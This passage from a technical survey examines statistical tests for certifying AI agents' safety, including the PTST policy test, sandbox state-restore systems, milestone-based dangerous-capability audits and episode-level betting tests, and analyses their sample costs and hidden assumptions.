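Bhandari and Russo's theorem does not directly apply here because it covers the set of all policies, whereas all the state-action pairs here share one budget, so a larger change to one pair leaves less room for the others. In the first version of their work, from May 2025, Ariu and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on the whole shared budget and stated a theorem that it converges to the lowest value. In a later version, they describe this procedure as a heuristic and leave a guarantee for future work. Their proof now splits the budget by giving each pair its own limit b(s,a), where the limits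 must satisfy Σ ω(s,a) b(s,a) ≤ β/t. Once the limits are fixed, a change to one pair no longer reduces the room for the others, and projected gradient descent provably approaches the lowest value for that split. The tester then takes the lowest result over all possible splits, which covers every model within the shared budget because each one fits some split.

### The algorithm and its guarantees

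PTST takes as inputs the policy, δ, the planned shares ω and a series of numerical tolerances ζ that shrink towards zero as the test goes on. It works as follows:

1. Sample every state-action pair once.
2. Update the estimate p̂, the agent's estimated value, the stopping level β and the KL budget β/t.
3. Search the splits of the budget, running projected gradient descent on each, for the model that minimises its own value times the estimated value. The product is negative when the two verdicts differ, so the same search works for "pass" and "fail".
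4. If the minimum found is at least ζ, stop and report the sign of the estimated value.
5. Otherwise, sample the pair that is furthest behind its planned share and return to step 2.

Two theorems support the procedure. Theorem 2 bounds the error of the search in step 3. For a fixed split, the error after k gradient steps is at most a constant divided by k. With a sufficiently fine grid of splits and enough gradient steps, the minimum found is never below the true minimum and exceeds it by at most ζ. The test therefore continues until the result reaches ζ instead of stopping at zero.

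By Theorem 3, PTST gives the wrong answer with probability at most δ for every δ, including 0.05 and 0.01. In the limit as δ shrinks to zero, the ratio of its expected number of samples to log(1/δ) is at most T*. This matches the lower bound in Theorem 1, so PTST is optimal, but only in this limit.

### How tractable the test is

Ariu and colleagues describe PTST as the first "computationally tractable" algorithm that is optimal for each individual MDP in a problem of this kind. An algorithm is usually called tractable if its computing time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The gradient descent for one split meets this standard, but the search over splits does not. The search tries every point on a grid with one dimension for each state-action pair, so the number of points grows exponentially with the number of pairs. With 25 pairs that receive equal shares, dividing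 the budget into 100 pieces would give a grid of about 10²⁶ points.

The proof requires a far finer grid than that. The running example has only two pairs, and a tolerance of ζ = 1 is generous, allowing an error of about 0.25 in the lowest value. Even so, at the point where the test should stop, the prescribed grid has about 15 trillion splits, each requiring about 470 billion gradient steps. This is the computation for one check of the stopping rule, and PTST checks the rule after every sample. These numbers come from worst-case constants. A sensible programmer would use far fewer steps, but then Theorem 2 would no longer apply.

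The number of gradient steps also grows with the inverse square of the smallest starting probability. A very rare starting state therefore greatly increases the computing time, though it barely changes the number of samples the test needs. If the agent in the running example started in a disaster state once in a million runs, that alone would multiply the prescribed number of steps by ten billion.

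Two papers suggest that no fast method exists for problems with shared budgets in general. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) restates a theorem about a fixed policy whose transition probabilities may lie anywhere in a polyhedron that ties different states together. The theorem shows that deciding whether the policy's worst-case value exceeds a given number is strongly NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. PTST's stopping rule requires very nearly the same decision. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a KL budget shared across states, as in PTST, and describes such problems as "generically intractable".

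The hardness theorem applies to polyhedra, though, and a KL budget has a smooth boundary, so a fast exact method for PTST's problem may still exist. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a similar decomposition into separate limits for a different family of shared budgets, and develops a method for computing the worst transition probabilities. Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, address the related problem of finding a good policy. They sample models at random according to how plausible they are given the data, and use the same distribution to decide when to stop. For now, PTST's guarantee requires an exponential search, so a tester who needs an answer soon has to do without the guarantee.

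### The cost of a finite δ

Suppose the computing problem were solved. PTST would still need far more samples than T* × log(1/δ) at any error probability a developer is likely to choose. The reason is the stopping level:

β = log(1/δ) + (S − 1) Σ log( e [1 + N(s,a)/(S − 1)] ),

where S is the number of states and the sum runs over all state-action pairs. The second term is a correction for not knowing the transition probabilities and for checking the evidence again after every sample. It doesn't depend directly on δ, so log(1/δ) eventually outgrows it as δ shrinks.

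For the running example with an even split and δ = 0.01, log(1/δ) is 4.6. The test stops after about 2,700 transitions, when the correction is 16.4 and β is 21.0. The leading term alone gives 600 transitions. With the best fixed proportions, the test takes about 2,000 transitions, while the leading term gives 460.

The limit is far from any error probability δ that a developer would use. The two parts of β become equal when δ is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and the correction shrinks to a tenth of β only when δ is about 10⁻⁸².

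The gap widens rapidly with the size of the system. With five states, five actions and 1,000 samples of each pair, the correction is about 650, while log(1/δ) is still 4.6. Lowering δ from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁵ adds only 30 to a β of about 657. Most of β comes from the 100 unknown transition probabilities, and the chosen error probability has little effect. With 100 states, 10 actions and 1,000 samples of each pair, the correction would be about 340,000. The instance-dependent bound is therefore a good guide to which agents are hard to test, but it does not reliably predict how many samples PTST will take.

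### Experiments on two, three and five states

Ariu and colleagues tried PTST on three small MDPs, with two, three and five states and as many actions as states. The discount factor was 0.9, and every state was equally likely to be the starting state. They sampled every state-action pair equally often, varied δ from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻², and averaged the results over 30 runs.

No earlier algorithm was designed for this problem, so PTST was compared with an adaptation of KLB-TS, which Al Marjani and Proutiere had developed for finding the best policy. The adapted version chooses between two policies, the one under test and another with a value of exactly zero. PTST stopped earlier on average in all three systems and at every δ tested, and its advantage tended to grow with the size of the system.

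The comparison gives PTST an advantage, because KLB-TS made no use of the fact that the second policy's value was zero, and its stopping rule replaces the difficult minimisation with a cruder, convex one. A better stopping rule was also available from *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes* (2021), by Al Marjani, Garivier and Proutiere. It improves the sample bound of the KLB-TS rule by at least a factor of two, and they noted that it also works with a generative model.

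A more serious problem is that the experiments used the heuristic instead of the search that Theorem 2 covers. The heuristic runs projected gradient descent on the whole shared budget for at most 20 steps, each equal to the gradient divided by 400. Even so, the projections took up most of the computing time.

Those settings look like they move the search too little to find the models that matter. The published rewards and probabilities for the two-state system give the policy a value of 0.21, so it should pass. The hardest confusing model raises one transition probability from 0.40 to about 0.62, but twenty steps of the stated size would change that probability by less than 0.02. The first version of the algorithm starts the search from even odds, and the later one starts from the estimated probabilities. With accurate estimates, the policy passes at both starting points, and a change that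 small would not make it fail. A search run as described would therefore rarely find a failing model, and the test would stop too early. Either the code differs from the description, or the reported stopping times are shorter than a correct test would allow. Counting errors over 30 runs would hardly help settle this, since a test with an error probability of 1% would usually make none.

Solving the stopping rule accurately for the published systems shows roughly what a correct PTST would need. The figures below are calculated on the assumption that the observed frequencies match the true probabilities, and those for three states also use a linear approximation.

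| System | Value | δ | Leading term | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, two actions | 0.21 | 10⁻² | 145 | about 960 |
| Two states, two actions | 0.21 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1,080 | about 2,000 |
| Three states, three actions | 0.10 | 10⁻² | 1,200 | roughly 40,000 |
| Three states, three actions | 0.10 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 9,000 | roughly 50,000 |

In the three-state system, reducing the error probability by a factor of ten trillion raises the number of samples needed by only about a quarter. The correction term accounts for most of the samples.

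### Several policies from one trajectory

PTST needs a generative model. Al Marjani and colleagues worked out how the lower bound for finding the best policy changes when the tester has only a single trajectory. The evidence needed stays the same, but the shares of samples must satisfy

ω(s) = Σ p(s|s′,a′) ω(s′,a′),

where ω(s) is the total share of state s and the sum runs over all pairs (s′,a′). In the long run, the system has to enter each state as often as it leaves it, so the tester can't study a rare state without also going through the states that lead to it. Al Marjani and colleagues also required that every state be reachable from every other. Otherwise the system might enter a group of states from which it could never return, and the tester would learn nothing more about the rest.

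In 2026, Wang and Ariu, two members of the PTST team, extended policy testing to this setting in *Adaptive Joint Testing of Policies in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. They consider a finite list of policies and a tester who follows one trajectory, choosing each action based on what has happened so far. The tester must decide whether each policy's value is positive, and the probability that all the answers are correct must be at least 1 − δ. A developer could use such a test to check several versions of an agent at once, because each observed transition gives information about every policy that might take the same action in the same state.

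Their algorithm, PT-ACE(μ), needs at most (1 + c) T* log(1/δ) samples in expectation as δ approaches zero. Here T* is the characteristic time for the joint problem under the best proportions that a trajectory can achieve, and c goes to zero as the parameter μ goes to zero. So a tester without a generative model can come as close as they like to the best possible rate by making μ small enough.

The result depends on two conditions. The first is ergodicity under an "anchor" policy, which broadly means that following this policy keeps bringing the system back to all its states. The running example meets such a condition because the agent always eventually recovers from a fault, but an agent that can permanently delete its only copy of a database does not. The second is that the algorithm runs with "certified numerical subroutines", which means the theorem assumes accurate solutions to the optimisation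 problems. As with Theorem 3, the bound on the number of samples does not show how many are needed at δ = 0.01.

### A route from formal verification

Researchers in formal verification, who prove that computer systems meet their specifications, have their own methods for similar problems. In statistical model checking, the tester samples an MDP with unknown transition probabilities to bound a quantity such as the highest probability of reaching a goal. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in most of the earlier work they reviewed.

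The usual procedure is to collect samples, compute a confidence interval for each transition probability, and derive bounds on the result. If the bounds are too wide, the tester collects more samples and tries again. But an ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the number of samples is fixed in advance, and here it depends on the results. Kueffner and colleagues prove that for standard intervals and a small enough error probability, there are transition probabilities for which an interval recomputed after every sample is certain to exclude the true value at some point. A developer who tests an agent every week until its confidence interval clears the threshold makes the same mistake. PTST avoids this mistake because its β allows for checks at every t.

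The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Kueffner and colleagues construct several kinds. One directly bounds the expected value of the next state, which is the quantity that matters for the final result, without bounding the individual transition probabilities. On their benchmarks, their software needed on average one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best tool.

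Unlike PTST, they don't need a generative model, since the tester only runs the system from its initial state, chooses actions along the way, and resets it when necessary. But the tester must know which transitions are possible, though not how probable they are, which PTST doesn't require. A lower limit on the probability of every possible transition will also do. With neither, no finite number of samples can guarantee a correct answer about whether the system ever reaches a goal, because an unseen transition of tiny probability could change the answer completely. Discounting protects policy testing from this problem, since a sufficiently improbable transition has little effect on a discounted value.

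Kueffner and colleagues give each state-action pair its own share of δ and its own confidence set. This removes the competition between pairs that makes PTST's search require so much computation, and the tester can find the worst case with standard methods. But the tester must allow for every pair being at its worst at once. For the running example with an even split, one of their tests would need about 200 × log(1/δ) transitions in the limit of small δ, compared with 129 × log(1/δ) for PTST.

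At δ = 0.01, however, the same test would stop after about 1,800 transitions, while PTST would take 2,700, because the test's correction for repeated checking is much smaller than PTST's. PTST would stop sooner only if δ were below about one in a hundred million. Although PTST is asymptotically optimal, it is therefore the worse choice here for a developer with an ordinary error probability.

PTST could use the smaller correction, because multiplying the test statistics of Kueffner and colleagues across all state-action pairs gives a valid stopping level for a shared budget too. In the running example, this lowers β from 21 to about 12, and the test stops after about 1,500 transitions. With five states, five actions and 1,000 samples of each pair, the correction falls from about 650 to about 320, which is still 70 times log(1/δ) at δ = 0.01.

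## Starting a real agent from any chosen state

All the sample counts so far assume that the tester can draw the samples. With a simulated Markov decision process, this takes one line of code. A language-model agent is a program that sends text to a language model, carries out the commands the model writes back, adds the results to the text and repeats. To draw one sample from such an agent, the tester has to put its text, its files, its running programs and any outside services into a chosen condition, let it take one step, and record where it ends up. The policy test applies only if five things are true:

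- The tester can list the states.
- The tester can put the agent into any of them.
- The next state depends on nothing except the current state and action.
- The transition probabilities stay the same throughout the test.
- The tester knows the reward for every state and action.

The calculation also uses the policy's action probabilities, and nobody can list these in a table for a large language model. A tester can avoid this problem, as the running example does, by giving each state a single action, "let the agent take its next step". The model's choices then become part of the transition probabilities.

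### Too many states or too few

The complete text of everything the agent has read and written so far is an obvious choice of state, because it is the model's only input, but there are far too many such texts. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *SPROUT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent whose text could be about 128,000 tokens long. With 100,000 different tokens, the number of possible texts of that length has about 640,000 digits.

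Most of those texts are gibberish, so a fairer count includes only what might happen in a run. If each step can end in only ten ways and a run lasts 30 steps, there are 10³⁰ possible full-length histories. PTST begins by sampling every state once, which would take about two million times the age of the universe at a million samples per second. Discounting doesn't help much. With γ = 0.9, a tester who ignored everything after the tenth step would still face ten billion histories and leave out about a third of the total weight.

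A table of histories also wastes most of what the tester learns, because a sample from one row provides no information about any other row. A history only grows, so no run visits the same one twice. Separate runs soon diverge too, if only because a command prints a different time. Liu and colleagues searched 248 recorded runs for points that matched a state they had already saved. The full history matched exactly in 2 runs, and the files on disk matched in 91.

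Using only the files would therefore make the state more manageable, but it may leave out something that affects what happens next. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) built a repair task that stored some of the progress in a database outside the code repository. They stopped partway through and started new agents from that point. The agents solved the task in 4 of 5 attempts with the whole machine restored, and in none with only the code changes restored. Defining the state as "the contents of the repository" would put both situations in the same row of the table. This is one small experiment on a task designed to show the effect, and Graviet works for Daytona, the company whose sandbox they used. But the paper doesn't seem promotional, since it also reports that restoring whole machines did worse than starting afresh on the main set of tasks.

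In the running example, a hidden cause can make the tester's estimate far too high. Suppose half of all faults are minor and half are serious. At each step, the agent recovers from a minor fault with probability 0.95 and from a serious one with probability 0.05, but the tester's list of states contains only "in order" and "in fault". A tester who always restores a fault that has just begun will see the agent recover half the time, calculate the same value as before, 4.08, and pass the agent. Its true value is about −1.86, because serious faults last 20 steps on average.

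A tester who watched the running agent instead would see it recover in only about 10% of the steps it spends in fault, because nearly all of those steps belong to serious faults. Both testers measured correctly, but their results differ because the state "in fault" has no single recovery probability. Taking more samples would not change that.

### Sampling every state

If the tester can't sample some state, they can't gather evidence against confusing models that differ from the truth only in that state. Ariu and colleagues therefore require every state-action pair to receive a positive share of the samples. In the running example, a tester who could never put the agent into the fault state couldn't rule out any recovery probability, including those below 0.23, at which the agent fails, so the test would never stop.

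To start a language-model agent from a chosen state, the tester has to restore the previous agent's text as well as the machine, because the text is part of the state. In one case that Graviet and Shah inspected, an agent placed in a restored machine without its predecessor's text used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000 over 11. The new agent had the files but had to work out again how everything fitted together.

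### Fixed probabilities and known rewards

The transition probabilities stay fixed only if the language model, its settings, its tools and the services it uses don't change during the test. If the model's provider updates it halfway through, the estimate p̂ averages two agents. That average can clear the threshold even if the current agent does not, and δ says nothing about the chance of this mistake. (Changes after release raise a separate problem.)

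The samples must also be independent, and copying a machine can easily violate this. A program's memory includes the state of its random-number generator, so if the tester restores the same memory a hundred times, the program may draw the same "random" numbers each time. The tester would then have one sample instead of a hundred.

Known rewards are probably the easiest condition to meet. For coding tasks, a program can check the final result. Liu and colleagues score a solution 1 if it passes and 0 if it does not, and the developer can assign this reward to the last step. But the state must contain everything the checker reads. In Graviet and Shah's repair task, the checker read the database, so the contents of the repository were not enough to determine the reward, let alone the next state. If people or another language model assign the scores, the rewards are uncertain, so the tester would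 have to sample them too, and PTST does not account for that.

### How fast a sandbox can go back

Engineers have made rapid progress on restoring an agent's machine, mostly to train agents and let them retry rather than to certify them. They run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't easily affect anything outside.

In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) save both the files an agent works on and the memory of its running process. They found that, on average, only about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the files change from one step to the next, so DeltaBox records only the changes. To save the files, it freezes the current layer of changes and adds an empty one on top. To save the process, it makes a frozen copy that shares memory with the original until one of them changes something.

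DeltaBox first appeared in May 2026. In the version presented that November, saving the agent's state takes 10.83 milliseconds, which adds no delay because the agent is waiting for the language model anyway. Returning to a saved state takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if the frozen copy is no longer in memory. Two existing sandboxes took 425 and 644 milliseconds on the same software tasks. Restarting the agent and repeating its earlier commands took 14.2 seconds.

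Restoring states for the 2,700 transitions that PTST takes in the running example would take about 5 seconds with DeltaBox and nearly 11 hours with repeated commands. Certifying a disaster rate of one in a million requires 41 million clean transitions, and restoring states for those would take about 21 hours with DeltaBox and about 18 years with repeated commands. The agent's own steps would add to these times. With DeltaBox, they would take up most of the total, since each step needs a call to the language model.

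DeltaBox does not save everything. All copies of an agent on one virtual machine share the operating system's kernel and any files outside the task's own folder. If an agent changes a shared file in one sample, the change may affect the next sample, so the samples may not be independent. DeltaBox also does not undo changes outside the sandbox, so an entry the agent added to a database on another computer remains after the restore.

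*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles some of these remote changes. It saves local files and processes, and places an intermediary between the agent and the remote service. When the agent changes a database, the intermediary copies the affected rows, makes the change, then records which rows are new. To return to a saved state, Planarian undoes the remote changes in reverse order, then restores the local machine. On 50 database tasks, with a save after every request, the system added 3% to the running time. On a set of system-administration tasks without a remote database, it added 1%.

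Several of Planarian's limits matter more for certification than for its intended use. The prototype handles only SQL databases, and it assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent can see. Two copies of the agent can't use the same remote database in parallel unless the database itself supports separate branches. Planarian also rejects any request that it can't undo. This is sensible protection for a user, but it prevents the tester from observing what follows an irreversible request, which may be what the certificate is supposed to cover.

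Planarian also lets the agent keep its memory of failed attempts when it goes back, so that it can do better next time. A tester needs that memory erased, because an agent that remembers the previous sample is no longer in the same state. Even saving may disturb the measurement. In experiments with computer games, Guo and colleagues included a version that saved after every step but never went back, in case the pauses affected the timing. It scored higher than the agent that didn't save.

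SPROUT, released in October 2026, saves the disk and the agent's text after every turn, but not the machine's memory. It can leave memory out because Liu and colleagues ban background programs, so nothing is running between turns. To return to a saved state, SPROUT starts a fresh virtual machine from the saved disk and gives the agent its text from the same moment. Of these systems, SPROUT comes closest to what a policy test needs, provided the deployed agent obeys the same ban. Branching from saved states instead of always starting over cut the time for one training step from 3.77 hours to 2.28.

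SPROUT can return only to states that some earlier run has visited. Liu and colleagues call this "local access". It is more limited than a generative model, which can start from any state. A tester who wants to know what the agent would do in a state it has never reached has to build that state by hand.

### What a restore cannot bring back

Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, restored agents that operate apps through a graphical interface. Their method saves the browser's memory as well as the files. Restoring takes about 3 seconds, while repeating ten earlier actions takes 11 to 16 seconds and is unreliable, since a page may load more slowly the second time. They checked the restore by comparing what the agent saw, and how its task was graded, before and after. They say that such checks "do not constitute proof of complete state equivalence" and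 can't guarantee the same future behaviour when outside services or events with unpredictable timing are involved.

Their caution is justified because two machines can show the same screen and still behave differently a minute later, if one is waiting for a message. A policy test requires both machines to have the same distribution over next states, and comparing screens can reveal only some of the differences between two distributions.

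An agent's effects on other people are even harder to undo. If an agent sends a customer a rude email, the tester can restore the mailbox but can't make the customer forget the email. A refund reverses a payment, but both parties still know about it, and the bank may have flagged it. Published secrets remain public. A tester can replace the customer, the bank and the public with stand-ins, but the samples then come from a simulator and carry its errors.

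### Audits that start at milestones

Some testers already start agents from prepared states to find out whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with many steps. Agents so rarely complete such tasks from start to finish that testing whole attempts reveals little. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore divided such tasks into ordered milestones, prepared a state at the start of each milestone, and ran the agent from there ten times. In a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Treating the milestones as independent, the researchers concluded that the chance of completing the whole task in one trial was very probably below one in 2,700.

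A deployed agent may get far more than one trial. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, asked what a record without any successes implies about a whole campaign of attempts. In their model, the agent must pass k milestones in order, and each attempt at a milestone uses one unit of a budget B. The agent moves on to the next milestone if it succeeds and falls back to its last checkpoint if it fails. The model ranges from having no checkpoints, so that every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, to letting the agent keep every milestone it has passed.

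The difference is enormous. Without checkpoints, the agent needs k successes in a row. If it keeps its progress, any k successes will do.

| Four milestones | Failure erases all progress | Failure erases nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of completion in 100 attempts, if each succeeds 1% of the time | about 1 in a million | about 1.8% |
| Attempts certified by ten failures at each milestone | 169 (185 with a computer-assisted bound) | 10 |
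| Failures needed to certify a million attempts | about 1,200 | about 16 million |

For the second row, the certificate says that the chance of completing the task within the budget is at most 1%, and the method errs with probability at most 2.5%. The calculation starts from the success probabilities that the record has not ruled out. If the agent had probability p of succeeding at each milestone, forty failures would occur with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. This falls to 2.5% when p is about 0.088, so the tester can rule out anything higher. (The four probabilities need not be equal, but their product is largest when they are.)

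Without checkpoints, a run of four successes in B attempts can start at B − 3 points, so the chance of completion is at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. It slightly overstates the risk, and a computer search over all the remaining combinations of probabilities raises the budget to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% after ten attempts and 1.2% after eleven, so the certificate covers at most ten attempts.

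The third row uses a stricter limit, a one in 10,000 chance of completion. If failure erases nothing, certifying a campaign of a million attempts takes 16 million failed tests.

Most tasks fall between the two extremes, with checkpoints that divide them into stretches of different lengths. Over a long campaign, the agent will nearly always get through the short stretches, so testing them hardly helps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that when the tolerated risk is very small, the most efficient audit divides nearly all its tests equally among the milestones in the stretches that remain hard. If the campaign is just long enough to give the agent a fair chance of getting through a stretch, the milestones in that stretch still need some tests, but fewer than the hard ones.

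Whoever deploys the agent partly decides which column applies. DeltaBox, Planarian and SPROUT all let an agent return to the point just before a mistake. If a developer audits an agent on the assumption that failures erase its progress, then releases it with such a system, the certification is based on the wrong column.

### The transport assumption

The budgets of 169 and 10 hold only if the probabilities measured from prepared states are at least as high as those in deployment. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption. It requires that, after every possible history, the agent's chance of passing its next milestone be no higher than the audited probability for that milestone. They acknowledge that the audit does not test this. Their model also assumes that the agent cannot skip milestones or reach the goal by another route.

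This requires less than the policy test does in one respect. Hidden causes are allowed as long as they never raise the agent's chance of success above the audited figure. They can lower it, because the audit needs only an upper limit on the risk. In a policy test, a change in a probability can raise or lower the value.

The assumption is still open to doubt. A prepared state may contain none of the notes, half-finished scripts and records of failed attempts that an agent accumulates on its way to the third milestone. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task, which is the dangerous kind of error.

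SPROUT's results show how much the text in a restored state can affect an agent's success. Liu and colleagues used it to resume failed runs on a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved 85.8% of the tasks when each resumed run began with a step chosen using the grader's feedback, and 49.6% without that step. Few deployed agents get feedback from a grader, but many get help from a user who knows what went wrong. An audit that starts from prepared states without that help would miss its effect.

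### A factor that all attempts share

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a small counterexample in which every audited probability is correct but the conclusion is still badly wrong. The agent has two milestones to reach and two attempts, and it keeps its progress. Before each campaign, a random draw determines whether the agent will succeed at everything, with probability r, or at nothing. For example, the agent might be trying to break into a server whose owner may or may not have changed the default password.

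The auditor prepares a fresh campaign with its own server for every run, so the agent passes each of the two milestones with probability r. The model multiplies these probabilities and gives r² as the chance of completing the task. But in a real campaign, the same server appears at both milestones. An agent that passes the first is certain to pass the second, so the true chance is r. If r is 1%, the certificate would give the chance as one in 10,000 instead of one in 100.

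A larger audit would measure r more precisely but leave the same error in the result. As with the minor and serious faults, the state is missing something that persists from step to step. The problem is worse here because the benefit of a milestone audit comes from multiplying small probabilities, and a shared factor removes that benefit completely.

If a single hidden factor decides all four milestones, the record of forty failures in fresh campaigns rules out only values of r above 8.8%. The agent could still have an 8.8% chance of passing all four milestones in its first four attempts, so the record certifies no budget of four or more attempts at the 1% level. The tester would need 368 failures in fresh campaigns to bring r below 1%, the same number as for testing the whole task without milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a matching 2020 result by Bishop and Povyakalo on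 software built from several components. When failures may depend on one another in any way, testing components separately can be no better than testing the complete system.

An auditor could look for shared factors by letting the agent continue after it passes a milestone and comparing its success rate at the next one with the rate from prepared states. In the password example, even one campaign that passed the first milestone would be a reason for suspicion. A record with no successes makes the certificate look most reassuring, but it contains no such campaign, so the auditor has nothing to compare.

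### Letting the agent run instead

One reply is that testers should stop preparing states. With trajectory access, the tester lets the agent run and observes it only in states it has actually reached, so nobody has to restore a machine or assume that a prepared state resembles a natural one. Wang and Ariu's joint test already works this way.

This removes only one of the five conditions. The tester still has to list the states, include every hidden cause in them, keep the probabilities fixed and know the rewards. The joint test also needs a system that keeps returning to all its states. If the agent can get stuck, the tester has to reset it, which again requires restoring a state.

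The reply also assumes that actually reaching every relevant state is practical and safe. Suppose a tester wants to learn what an agent does once it has the password to a payment system. With only trajectory access, the tester has to wait until the agent obtains the password and then watch. The test can cause the harm it was meant to prevent if the payment system is real. If the tester uses a copy instead, they have to assume that it behaves like the original, which is another transport assumption.

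SPROUT's local access suggests a compromise in which the tester runs the agent normally, saves the states it reaches, and starts further samples from them. For the agent that falls into fault once in a million steps, the tester would wait about a million steps for one fault, save that state and restore it 100 times, instead of running the agent for 50 million steps.

But all 100 samples come from the same fault. If faults can be minor or serious, the tester will conclude that the agent recovers 95% of the time or 5% of the time, depending on which kind came first. To find out how common each kind is, the tester has to wait for many separate faults, which take a million steps each. Restoring a state reduces the number of steps needed to estimate what happens after it, but doesn't help estimate how often the agent reaches that state or which other states it might have reached.

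## Trials of whole episodes on robots and software agents

A tester who can't restore an agent's states can still run an episode test, which uses only the final scores of complete runs on tasks like those the agent will face after release. The average of those scores estimates the policy's value without a table of states or transition probabilities. Roboticists and developers of language-model agents already evaluate their systems this way, though often with too few episodes to support a verdict.

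### Why hidden states do no harm

An episode's score is a random number, and the test concerns only its average, so the arithmetic is the same whether the system has two states or 10³⁰ possible histories. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) apply this to robots in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* They model a robot that sees only part of the state of its surroundings, then treat each trial as a coin flip whose probability of heads is the robot's success rate.

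In the earlier example of an agent whose faults are either minor or serious, a tester who restored fresh faults calculated a value of 4.08 and passed the agent. The scores of whole episodes would average about −1.86, the agent's true value, so an episode test would fail it. Factors that persist through an episode cause no problem either, as long as they are drawn afresh for each episode. In the password example, a whole campaign succeeds with probability r, so the campaign scores measure r instead of r².

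The same holds for agents that work together. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When the two agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where either did. A developer who tested them separately and multiplied their failure rates would badly underestimate how often both fail. Scores for whole missions include these joint failures.

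### Counting episodes

Suppose the developer allows the agent to fail on at most 10% of tasks, and its true failure rate is 5%. If episodes are independent, each one yields on average 0.0167 units of evidence against a failure rate of 10%. At δ = 0.01, the test takes 4.6 / 0.0167 ≈ 276 episodes to leading order. An agent with a failure rate of 8% would need about 1,900 episodes.

A tester can run such a test, and stop at any time, by treating it as a series of bets. They start with an imaginary stake of 1, multiply it by 1.056 after every success and halve it after every failure. If the agent fails 10% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 1, and if it fails more often, the average is below 1. By Ville's inequality, a stake that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The tester can therefore pass the agent as soon as the stake reaches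 100, however often they have checked. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that, with the best multipliers, this is Wald's test.

Those multipliers suit an agent that fails 5% of the time. If it failed 8% of the time, the stake would tend to shrink, even though the agent meets the limit. Practical tests therefore adjust the bet as scores come in, or divide the stake among several bets. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses this kind of betting to test how often a control system fails, and gives a formula for the minimum number of trials. With the largest possible bet, a 10% limit and δ = 0.01, even an agent that never fails needs 44 episodes.

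A cruder test can be much more expensive. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stops when a confidence interval around the observed failure rate no longer contains the limit. For the 5% agent, its formula gives about 1,550 episodes, because the interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for outcomes as variable as the flips of a fair coin. (Its allowance for repeated checks is also slightly too small to hold for ever when the true rate is near 50%.)

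For the running example, the score of an episode is its discounted sum of rewards, which lies between −54 and 10. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the width of this range, 64, and the agent's margin of 4.08:

n = 64² × log(1/δ) / (2 × 4.08²) ≈ 565 episodes.

With exactly 565 episodes, the uncertainty equals the margin, so the agent would pass the test only about half the time. By the same inequality, four times as many episodes would guarantee a 99% chance of passing.

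The scores vary much less than their range suggests, with a standard deviation of about 6.6, and a betting test can exploit this. The largest bet that can't make the stake negative multiplies it by 1 + score/54 after each episode. The stake reaches 100 after about 70 episodes. Since no episode can run forever, the tester can stop each one after 50 steps and assume the worst for the remaining steps. That raises the number to about 77 episodes, or 3,800 steps.

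The tester can also turn a discounted value into a pass-or-fail score by ending each run with probability 0.1 after every step and recording only the final reward. The average final reward is one-tenth of the policy's value, so the value is positive exactly when fewer than 15.6% of runs end in fault. The true fault rate is 9.2%, and the tester needs about 260 runs averaging ten steps each.

| Test of the running example, δ = 0.01 | Access needed | Data |
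|---|---|---|
| PTST, leading term, even split | any state | 600 transitions |
| PTST, with its correction | any state | 2,700 transitions |
| Episodes, Hoeffding's inequality | starting states | 565 episodes |
| Episodes, boldest bet | starting states | 77 episodes, 3,800 steps |
| Episodes, final reward only (leading term) | starting states | 260 episodes, 2,600 steps |

The generative model cuts the leading term of the number of steps by a factor of four to six, depending on how the tester divides the samples. PTST's correction for unknown transition probabilities cancels nearly all of that reduction. The smaller correction from formal verification brings the total to about 1,500 transitions, a modest reduction. To get it, the tester has to list the states, restore any of them at will and hope that no hidden cause is missing.

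The exchange looks better for rare faults, but only if the tester already knows which state is dangerous and can set it up. Otherwise, the tester needs 4.6 million disaster-free episodes to show that disasters occur in fewer than one in a million. Those episodes contain about as many steps as the 41 million transitions calculated earlier.

### What the tester still has to assume

Episodes must be independent draws from the conditions of deployment. Suppose the agent relies on a service that has good and bad days equally often. The agent fails on 1% of tasks on good days and 25% on bad ones, so its overall failure rate is 13%, above the limit of 10%. If the tester runs every episode on one day and that day is good, the agent will pass after about 65 episodes. The chance of a wrong verdict is therefore close to 50%, whatever δ the tester chose.

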